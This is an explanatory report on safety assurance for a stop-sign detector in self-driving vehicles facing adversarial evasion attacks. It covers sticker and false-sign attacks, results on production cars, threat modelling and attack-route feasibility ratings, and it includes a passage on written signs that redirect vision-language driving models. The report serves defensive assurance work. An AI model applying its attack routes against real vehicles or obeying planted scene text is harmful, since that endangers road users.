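# Assuring safety-critical computer vision against evasion attacks

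## What is an evasion attack, and what does assurance have to show?

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model, while the model is in use, to make it give a wrong output. In computer vision the input is an image, and the attacker may edit the image file or change something in front of the camera. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The standard illustration is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which drivers can still read but a car's camera system fails to recognize. Anyone who puts a computer vision system into a road vehicle, an aircraft or a hospital has to justify trusting it even though someone may attack it this way.

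Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 2004 attacks on spam filters among the early cases. Interest grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported finding, for every image tested, a barely visible change that made a deep network misclassify it.

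An evasion attack alters the inputs to a finished model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data. A backdoor attack needs both steps, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and shows it to the model later. Tight control over the data supply helps against poisoning, but it doesn't prevent evasion, such as someone placing a sticker in the camera's view.

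### From pixels to labels and boxes

An image classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up, applies simple nonlinear functions and repeats this over many layers, until it has one probability for each possible label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. A classifier gives one answer per image, however many objects the image contains.

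A vehicle needs a detector, which also locates each object. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for YOLO v2, a leading real-time detector at the time. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position and size, a probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the object probability by that of the likeliest class and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. A last step removes near-duplicates that overlap heavily.

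The threshold helps the attacker because the score of each box on the sign only has to fall below it, not to zero. But he has to achieve this for all the boxes at once, wherever the sign appears in the image and however large it is, which makes a detector harder to fool than a classifier.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack in a form that most later work uses. Let x be the image, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights, L the loss and d the change. The attacker looks for

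$$\max_{d \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + d,\, y)$$

where S is the set of changes open to him. In words: of all the permitted changes, find the one that makes the model most wrong. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, just as training calculates how it responds to each weight, and so he can climb towards a high loss without guessing. To hide a sign from a detector, Eykholt and colleagues replaced the loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and searched for a change that pushes this number below the threshold.

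Any claim of robustness is a claim about a particular S. Three limits are common:

- **Largest change to any pixel**, written $\max_i |d_i| \le \epsilon$. On an ordinary 8-bit image, ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move every value by one brightness step.
- **Total squared change**, written $\sum_i d_i^2 \le \epsilon^2$. The attacker may change a few pixels a good deal if he leaves the rest nearly alone.
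- **A patch of limited area.** Outside the patch d is zero; inside it the attacker may print what he likes.

Stickers fall under the last of these. Most research uses the first two. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call those two highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but defend their use because the limits are exact and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Success under these limits does not imply success under realistic ones. For example, a detector that withstands a faint change to every pixel may still miss a sign when a black rectangle covers a small part of it.

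### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why small changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total increases by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Larger images have more input values, so the same ε can shift the total further.

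For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With ε = 1/255 and weights of size 0.01, the chosen change moves the total by about 5.9. If the signs of the shifts are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times less. The two changed images would look equally clean to a person.

Experiments show the same gap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Chosen changes of a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small digit-recognition network, which got every image wrong under chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 but made no errors under random noise of size 0.1.

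The arithmetic is an incomplete account of deep networks. It assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network behaves as one linear function, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict this. A newer candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, but also wrote that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause. An older explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well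 on clean images but break under small changes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to join the two explanations, but still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question. Nobody can yet argue that a design has removed the cause, so an assurance case has to rest on what tests and proofs show about the particular model.

### Kinds of attack

In a digital attack, the attacker edits pixel values directly. Doing this to a vehicle requires access to the data path behind the camera, and someone with that access has simpler ways to do harm. In a physical attack, the attacker changes only objects in the scene. The change must still work after printing and across different distances, viewing angles and lighting, so attackers optimise it over many views of the object instead of a single picture. It must also work for long enough. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing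 isn't Believing*, point out that fooling a detector in one or a few video frames is not enough, and they cite tests in which printed signs that fooled classifiers did not fool standard detectors. A photograph of a misread sign is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work against a moving car.

Zhao and colleagues also use the terms "hiding attack" and "appearing attack" for the two types that matter most for safety. A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there, while an appearing attack makes it report one that is not. The definition of an appearing attack needs a further condition, since a perfect copy of a stop sign would fool drivers too. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that people do not see the target sign in the object, and checks this with a user study. One earlier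 design carrying the word "STOP" failed because 68% of participants took it for a stop sign.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to submit images and observe the outputs, or can develop an attack on another model that may transfer to the target. Eykholt and colleagues designed a poster against YOLO v2 that hid a stop sign from it in 72.5% of outdoor frames. The same poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, in 40.2% of outdoor frames. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives partial protection at best, and Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except easily replaced secrets such as keys.

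### The running example: a stop-sign detector

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York, works through the safety engineering of a road-sign detector for a self-driving vehicle. BSI, the British standards body, published the document to show how to apply a specification on AI in road vehicles. The system's first stage takes frames from a video camera, evens out the light, removes noise and resizes the image. It may reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy. The detector then draws boxes and assigns each a sign type. Its results go into an object database, which also takes data from other channels and tracks what is around the vehicle. A decision component uses the database to steer and brake.

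A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in certain circumstances. According to Hawkins, a detector can produce a hazard by leaving an object out of the database, adding one that does not exist, or recording one in the wrong place. If a stop sign is missing from the database, the vehicle may drive into a junction without stopping. If the database contains a stop sign that does not exist, the vehicle may brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it or swerve around it. A misplaced sign can make the vehicle obey an instruction meant for another lane or exit. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, explains that such errors spread because planning relies on the output of perception and control relies on planning.

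A safety requirement states what a component must do to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and works down to a probability per sign. From the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the decision component needs, he then arrives at requirements per frame:

- **SR1:** the detector must correctly detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
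- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The wording is ambiguous. It probably means that the detector must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of such frames, but it could also mean that it must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence.
- **SR3:** the detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

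A hiding attack threatens SR1, and an appearing attack threatens SR2. In outdoor tests by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers hid the sign in 63.5% of frames, well above the 5% allowed under SR1. But they tested only up to about 9 metres from the sign, and Zhao and colleagues only up to 25 metres. Neither experiment tested whether a vehicle would already have registered the sign from further away.

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system meets its requirements and that the requirements are the right ones. It includes testing, analysis, design review and monitoring in service. When a system does well in a test, an assurance engineer asks what claims the result supports, under which conditions, and what could make it misleading.

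A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A case for driving on British roads in daylight does not cover driving at night in snow. Hawkins builds such a case for the detector, with evidence of its robustness to rain, fog, glare, changes in lighting, and partly hidden or damaged signs. His list of conditions does not include signs that someone has deliberately altered.

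### Why ordinary safety statistics mislead

SR1 is less demanding than it looks because it sets a proportion of frames and does not limit how the failures are spread. A detector could miss one altered sign in every frame and still meet the 95% figure, provided that it read the other signs on the route well enough. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames per second. If each frame failed independently 5% of the time, the probability of missing ten given frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion. A sticker on the sign, however, appears in every frame, so it can cause failures in all of them. Engineers already distrust the independence assumption because fog and dirt make failures correlated to some extent, but an attacker does this deliberately.

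More random testing does not solve this. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion trials, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. For trained agents, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that finding a single failing input by random testing can take more resources than the entire training. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes an extreme case, a rule that correctly sorts numbers into positive and negative unless the number is a ratio of whole numbers. A number drawn at random is practically never such a ratio, so the rule passes every random test, yet every number has a failing number arbitrarily close to it. The paper questions whether a real network would resemble this rule, so the example proves only that a system can pass every random test and still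 have a failure next to every input.

Ordinary testing estimates the average loss over unaltered images, and a few hundred samples may give a fair estimate. Security depends on the average of the highest loss an attacker can cause by altering each image. Calculating that average requires finding the worst alteration for every image, which is usually intractable. Testers therefore run the best attacks they have and learn only that the true average is at least as high as the one they measured.

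*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) argues that a yes-or-no verdict on worst-case robustness is often misleading, because hardly any model can withstand every change to every input. It argues instead for a probability of failure weighted by the inputs expected in use. This is the more useful measure for hazards such as rain and worn paint. An attacker makes it less useful by changing which inputs occur, and records of past driving don't show how often people will put stickers on signs. Carlini and colleagues themselves doubt that many people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars, but that doesn't provide a failure rate to use in the calculation.

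The stop-sign detector therefore needs two kinds of claim. For ordinary causes, its developer has to show that failures are rare enough across the conditions in which the vehicle operates. For attacks, the developer has to support a conditional claim that, given the changes a realistic attacker could make, either the detector still meets SR1 to SR3 or the rest of the vehicle keeps the failure from hurting anyone.

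## Which attacks have worked on vision systems in use?

Most published attacks on road-sign recognition target models that the researchers trained or downloaded themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on cars sold to the public in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Nearly all the attacks failed, but two worked every time against one car. The implications for the stop-sign detector depend on the details of the test and on what a vehicle does with a sign after detecting it.

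### Thirty attacks on four production cars

The team borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. It names five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but does not say which four it used. In each car, a camera behind the windscreen detects signs and a display shows them to the driver. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize 25 mph speed limit signs (one car does both), so the team had five functions to attack.

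The team tried six hiding attacks against each function, for a total of 30 combinations. The attacks came from three published methods, by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues, and Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022). Carmakers keep their models secret, so the team optimised each method on two freely available stand-in detectors (surrogate models), YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the carmakers' models.

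The tests were run on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as a success if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign means before the car passes it. The signs were on the roof only for the test, so maps could not have helped the cars detect them.

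The unaltered signs appeared on the display in every run. The altered signs also appeared in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the altered stop sign did not appear on one car's display in any of the three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to unfamiliar models.

Published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The method of Jia and colleagues had the best record, having transferred in 89.8% of cases and succeeded against an unnamed production car, but it failed against all four cars here. The method of Eykholt and colleagues had transferred in only 18.9% of cases, yet it produced one of the two successes. The car it fooled missed the stop sign under two of the six attacks but displayed the speed limit under all six. A developer therefore can't show that a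 product is safe by citing the low average or good results for another function of the same car.

The low average is less reassuring than it looks. Three runs per combination cannot rule out a moderately effective attack, because one that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues answer that each run already contains many chances for the result to vary, and that 30 runs per combination would have taken so long that the light would have changed. The test speed also matters, because a hiding attack had to keep working for the whole approach, which lasts about 22 seconds at 5 mph, six times as long as at 50 km/h. The team estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but it counted all sales of the five candidate brands and tested only one model from each of four.

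### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a normal sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove the car past where the sign had been. In three of the four cars, the system kept the detection in every run until the car had passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues call the longer retention in these cars spatial memorization.

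Storage changes what an attacker has to achieve. A hiding attack must work at every moment when the system could register the sign, because the system keeps any sign that it has registered. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose that a car has m separate chances to register a sign on its approach, and that the attack succeeds at each of them with probability f. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success for the whole approach are

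$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^{\,m}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-f)^{m}$$

The paper's formulas also let f vary with distance. With f = 50% and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds on 3% of approaches and an appearing attack on 97%.

When a car approaches a stop sign from 80 metres at 50 km/h, a system that processes ten frames a second gets about 57 frames. Suppose one detection is enough for the system to store a sign. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames then succeeds on 0.9⁵⁷ of approaches, or 0.25%. An attack that makes the system detect a false sign succeeds on 1 − 0.95⁵⁷ of approaches, or about 95%, even if it works in only 5% of frames.

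Real frames are not independent, because they all show the same sticker and the car moves only 1.4 metres from one to the next. At the extreme, all 57 frames succeed or fail together, and the rate for the approach equals the rate per frame. The truth lies between these figures. Wang and colleagues count in blocks of up to one second, because a sign shown for one second was always enough to trigger storage in the three cars that have it. Applied to the same approach, one-second blocks give the middle row of this table:

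| Assumption about the frames | Hiding attack, 90% per frame | Appearing attack, 5% per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 0.25% | 95% |
| Frames within each second succeed or fail together | 55% | 26% |
| All frames succeed or fail together | 90% | 5% |

An attack's success rate per frame is not enough to tell whether the attack is harmless or severe, so testers have to count results by the camera's whole approach to an object.

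A designer can shift the balance between hiding and appearing attacks by choosing how many detections the system needs before it stores a sign. Ordinary false alarms are already a reason to require more than one. On its likelier reading, SR2 allows a false report in just under 1% of the frames that contain no stop sign. At 1%, with independent frames and storage after one detection, the vehicle would store a false sign on 44% of all 80-metre stretches. Requiring three detections reduces this to 2%. It also cuts the success of the 5% appearing attack from 95% to 55%, which helps to meet SR2, but raises that of the 90% hiding attack from 0.25% to about 7%, which makes SR1 harder to meet.

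Averages over distance can mislead too. The team printed the three hiding attacks again and measured them outdoors in the setting that favours the attacker most, against the very models for which he had optimised them. It then estimated the success rate for a whole approach from 30 metres:

| Attack | Average per frame | Worst five-metre stretch | Estimate for the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
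| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The last column averages over three speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but mostly failed between 5 and 10 metres. If a system stores signs, detecting the sign that late may be enough to defeat the attack. However, it may be too late for the vehicle to stop, since a car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. The tests on the car-park roof judged success by whether a sign appeared on a display, whereas a self-driving vehicle needs to detect the sign while it still has room to brake.

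Storage cannot fully explain the 28 failures, because the one car that did not store signs withstood all six attacks on it, and the car that two attacks fooled does store them. Wang and colleagues present storage as one potential major factor, and they could not isolate others without access to the software. Their supporting evidence comes from six open detectors, on which the average transfer rate fell from 39.1% per frame to an estimated 12.6% per approach. This is closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars, but the two rates could be low for different reasons.

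### What the earlier demonstrations measured

The well-known image of a stop sign with a few black and white stickers comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers filmed a sign like this with a phone mounted on a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. A neural network labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

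That network was a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 17 types of US sign and whose weights they knew. They cut the sign out of every frame by hand before classifying it, so the experiment did not test sign detection. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended speed limit in 70% of images and a wrong answer of any kind in 90%. The experiment showed that a printed change can keep working as distance and angle change, and that stickers resembling graffiti are enough, but it did not involve a car's own recognition system.

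At first, such signs did not fool standard detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) reports that Lu and colleagues later fooled a detector, but only with large, clearly visible changes. The survey lists 19 attacks from 2017 to 2023, most of them on classifiers. They include shadows, imitation raindrops and a translucent patch on the camera lens.

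*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), from the car supplier Harman, came closer to testing a system in use. The researchers drove a production car past printed speed-limit signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign-recognition system. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

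The 40% is a share of signs that the team had already screened. The team had shown about 1,500 candidates on a television to a different classifier from the one it used to design them, kept about 100 that did well, and printed only some of those. The result is therefore a fair estimate for an attacker who has time to screen his designs, but a large overestimate for one who prints the first design he makes. Screening may also help explain why the 2019 result looks so much better for the attacker than the test of four cars, which used three existing methods unmodified.

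Success was also defined differently in the two studies. Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure if the car did not react to an altered sign, because they considered ignoring such a sign a valid response. The same outcome would have been a success in the test of four cars, where the aim was to hide the sign. Some signs unexpectedly froze the recognition system for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. A stop-sign detector that froze for a minute would miss every sign the car passed in that time, including unaltered ones.

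Most of the attacks on the Harman track tried to make the system misread a sign, for example by taking 50 km/h for 100. How storage affects misreadings depends on the design. If the system keeps its first reading, the attack has to work while the car is still far from the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the stored speed limit depends on what the system reads in the last stretch before the sign. Wang and colleagues raised this question but did not test it.

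There is less evidence on lane keeping in production cars. Morgulis and colleagues summarize a study of a Tesla by Tencent's Keen Security Lab. Heavily blurring a lane marking could make the car's lane detection miss it, and stickers on the road could make it detect a false lane, although the lab had not shown the false lane in real driving conditions. The lab also set off the automatic wipers by showing a noise pattern on an electronic display in front of the car. These findings concern single functions and do not establish that the car would leave its lane in traffic.

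### Making production cars report a false sign

If storage makes appearing attacks easier, production cars should be more vulnerable to them than to hiding attacks, and *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* offers some evidence that they are. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as road signs but most people do not, such as a sign-like shape with a ghost painted on it. The researchers drove two production cars past printed pictures, ten times for each arrangement, with the picture either ahead of the car or to the side. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of the runs.

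The gap between 97% and 6.67% is consistent with storage helping appearing attacks, but doesn't prove it. The two studies used different attacks and signs, and the 5 km/h picture was effective even without storage. It succeeded in 97.7% of frames in sunshine against the detector it was optimised for. The stop-sign picture worked in only 47.8% of frames at night. The paper argues that storage would make this attack certain to succeed in a commercial system, but it did not test that on a car.

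The researchers did not test either production car with a false stop sign, partly because one of the two does not recognize stop signs. The evidence on needless stops comes from a driving simulator, where the vehicle stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with three earlier designs. The researchers explain that the earlier signs failed because the vehicle detected them only from close up, too late to affect its decision. One success is therefore enough only if it comes early enough for the vehicle to act on it. The formulas for a whole approach omit this condition.

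A separate experiment with digital images helps explain why people and detectors classify these pictures differently. Without the word "STOP" in the design, people identified a stop sign in only 19% of judgements, while the detector reported one in 82% of images. The detector's rate was 69% without the usual colour and 62% without the usual shape. People apparently depend on the word, while the detector depends more on colour and shape. In the main user study, 21% of the 121 participants took the DiffSign pictures for real signs, so some human drivers might also brake for them.

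This is a reason to pay more attention to SR2 for the stop-sign detector. An appearing attack doesn't require access to a real sign, because the attacker can put the picture on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. However, the commercial evidence covers only two cars and two kinds of sign, and the paper warns against generalizing from them.

### Written text and models that read it

Some experimental vehicles and drones use large vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. These models can turn a camera view into a decision such as "stop" or "proceed", but they also read any words in the scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes an early demonstration in which a handwritten label on an object led CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify the object as whatever the label named. It also cites a benchmark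 in which text added to real scenes lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that change what a machine decides to do. One target was DriveLM, a research system that answers a chain of questions about the road before it chooses an action. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing and an attacker held up a sign reading "Proceed". DriveLM correctly decided to stop, but when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word, it decided to proceed. The attack therefore has to search over wording, colour, font, size and position. The attacker does not need the model's weights, but the researchers assume he knows the system's task and standing instructions and can test signs on the model beforehand.

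In simulation, the attack's highest success rates were 81.8% against DriveLM, 72.8% against a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, and 95.5% against an aerial object-tracking system. On a real robotic vehicle, its highest success rate was at least 87%. These are the best results against research systems, so they do not show how often a sign would misdirect a commercial drone or car.

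A written order could become a threat if the developer lets a vision-language model make or review the driving decision. It would have no special effect on the stop-sign detector, which doesn't follow instructions. Evidence that the detector withstands faint pixel changes would not address this attack, because the attacker uses large, readable letters.

Text in the scene can also delay a system's response. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a search for words that make the model reason for too long, which slows the robot down. If a car approaching a junction identifies a sign correctly but only after passing the stop line, that is as bad as missing the sign. Requirements such as SR1, which count correct detections, do not by themselves rule out such delays.

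### Malicious use

Researchers carried out every successful attack described above in a laboratory, in a simulator or on a test site. None is a documented case of malicious use that caused harm.

We can't tell from this record how often malicious attacks happen, because one could easily go unnoticed. The cars on the car-park roof only displayed signs to a driver. A driver who sees a stop sign will usually stop even if the display doesn't show it, and would have little reason to report the missing symbol. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like vandalism, and the attacker that Burbano and colleagues describe removes his message afterwards. After a crash, an investigator might be unable to tell a deliberate attack from a dirty sign or an ordinary detection error unless the vehicle had kept its camera frames.

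Experience with driver displays is a poor guide to self-driving vehicles, because a missed sign would directly affect how the vehicle behaves and an attacker would have more to gain.

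## How is a threat model for a deployed camera system written?

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, and with what aim, knowledge, access and means. A developer uses it to decide which attacks to test for, which the rest of the vehicle has to catch, and which to accept. For a stop-sign detector, the developer has to identify possible attacks by reasoning about what an attacker could do, rather than from past incidents, because researchers carried out the successful attacks on record.

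Carmakers have a standard procedure for writing threat models, the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, an international vehicle cybersecurity standard published in 2021. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) applies it to a car that unlocks with a Bluetooth key. The analyst lists what needs protection, describes the possible harm, traces the routes an attacker could take, rates each route and decides what to do about it. The same steps work for a camera system, although the usual examples involve hackers rather than people who use stickers to fool the camera.

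### Boundary, assets and harm

The analysis starts with the "item", the standard's word for the electronics and software that perform one function of the vehicle. Here the item consists of the camera, the software that prepares the images, the detector, the object database and the component that decides to brake. The analyst draws the flow of data between them and marks every interface an attacker could use. Xie and Wang name the diagnostic port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, USB and the cellular network. Their list omits the camera lens, which is the detector's most exposed interface because anyone on the street can put something in front of it without touching the car.

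Assets are the parts whose compromise could cause damage. The camera images and database entries must be correct and arrive on time, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. The stop sign belongs to the road authority and is not part of the item, so the analyst has to record separately that the vehicle relies on it.

The standard separates what the attacker does (a threat scenario) from the resulting harm (a damage scenario). The detector's two damage scenarios are a crash in a junction after it misses a stop sign and a rear-end collision after the car brakes for a false one. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021), which describes a risk assessment method built to comply with the standard, points out that the road user is the main stakeholder. A pedestrian's injury therefore counts in full, even if it costs the carmaker little.

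Xie and Wang score the impact on safety as 0 for no injuries, 10 for light or moderate injuries, 100 for severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and 1,000 if survival is uncertain or someone dies. They add points for financial, operational and privacy damage. A total of 100 or more is "Major" and 1,000 or more is "Severe". On this scale, driving through a stop sign is plausibly Severe and a rear-end collision plausibly Major.

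### The attacker's aim, knowledge and means

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's aim. An integrity violation makes the system give wrong outputs, an availability breakdown stops it from working in time, and a privacy compromise extracts confidential information. Hiding and appearing attacks are integrity violations. A sign that freezes the recognition system, as some signs did on the Harman test track, causes an availability breakdown. Stealing the detector's weights is a privacy compromise, and it matters here because the attacker can use the weights to prepare a stronger evasion attack.

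The taxonomy also lists six attacker capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the source code, the model, and the inputs at the time of use, plus the ability to submit queries. An evasion attacker needs control over the inputs, and some black-box attackers also need to submit queries. Stickers on a sign and a hacked camera cable both give control over the inputs, but they take very different amounts of effort, so the analyst has to rate each route separately.

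Vassilev and colleagues place gray-box attackers between white-box and black-box attackers. A gray-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its weights, or have similar training data. This may be the most realistic assumption for a car, because companies often train publicly available architectures on their own data. An attacker who learns which architecture a supplier uses can build a closer stand-in for its model.

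The attacker's means depend partly on what he can change without defeating his own purpose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arrange attackers by this constraint. At one extreme, the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original. Under looser constraints, the input must keep its content, so that drivers can still read the stop sign, or must only avoid looking suspicious. At the other extreme, the attacker may do anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no convincing example. The constraint determines the set S of permitted changes to test.

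### Finding the routes

Analysts can start from recorded attacks. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit research organization MITRE, describes techniques for attacking AI systems and labels each as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident.

Recorded cases show how attackers combine these techniques. PromptRiskDB, a separate site that republishes ATLAS entries, describes a team of authorized testers who attacked a commercial face identification service. They got access through a valid account, optimised a visual pattern on a stand-in model and then evaded the service with a physical patch. Someone attacking the stop-sign detector could similarly hire a car of the right model, design stickers using a similar detector, test them on the hired car and then put them on a sign in the street.

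MITRE's catalogue also covers physical routes. Its *Physical Countermeasures* entry includes patterns on stickers or T-shirts, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs. MITRE's Realized rating for evading an AI model should be read with care because it covers malware detectors and face checks as well as cameras on cars. MITRE rates interfering with a model through its physical surroundings as only Demonstrated.

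Of the catalogue's five ways of making adversarial data, only manual modification, which can mean plain trial and error, is labelled Realized. The methods that optimise a change mathematically are all labelled Demonstrated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case that fits this pattern, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising the changes. A threat model for the stop-sign detector should therefore include crude changes, such as a strip of black tape, as well as the optimised stickers common in the research literature.

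### Rating each route

ISO/SAE 21434 expresses feasibility as the effort that a successful attack takes. It permits several rating methods, and *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) traces the one used here to ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security. The analyst gives points for five factors and adds them up. Xie and Wang use these values:

| Factor | Least effort | In between | Most effort |
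|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day: 0 | up to a week: 1; up to three months: 4; up to six months: 17 | longer: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0 | proficient: 3; expert: 6 | several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0 | restricted: 3; confidential: 7 | strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | easy: 1; moderate: 4 | difficult or none: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4; custom-built: 7 | several custom-built items: 9 |

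Feasibility is High for a total of up to 13, Medium for 14 to 19, Low for 20 to 24, and Very low for 25 or more. A matrix then combines feasibility with impact to give a risk rating. For a Major impact, the risk rating is the same as the feasibility rating. For a Severe impact, it is one level higher, so risk ranges from Low to Critical.

The next table applies this to the stop-sign detector. The ratings are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each number. The first row provides a baseline and is not really an evasion attack on the model.

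| Route | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag over the sign, or sign removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | Severe | Critical |
| Stickers that hide the sign | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium | Severe | High |
| Printed false sign | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | High | Major | High |
| Light projected onto the sign to hide it | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Severe | High |
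| Camera feed altered inside the vehicle | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 38 | Very low | Severe | Low |

The sticker row assumes an expert who spends a month designing the stickers on public models and tests them on a car of the target model, which counts as specialised equipment. The false sign takes less preparation because one detection may be enough for the vehicle to store it, and the attacker can show it from his own van whenever he likes. A projector has to stay near the junction while vehicles pass, and strong sunlight may wash out its image. The attacker has to get into the vehicle's electronics to alter the camera feed. Xie and Wang describe a similar route, in which he connects to the diagnostic port and changes the software of a control unit.

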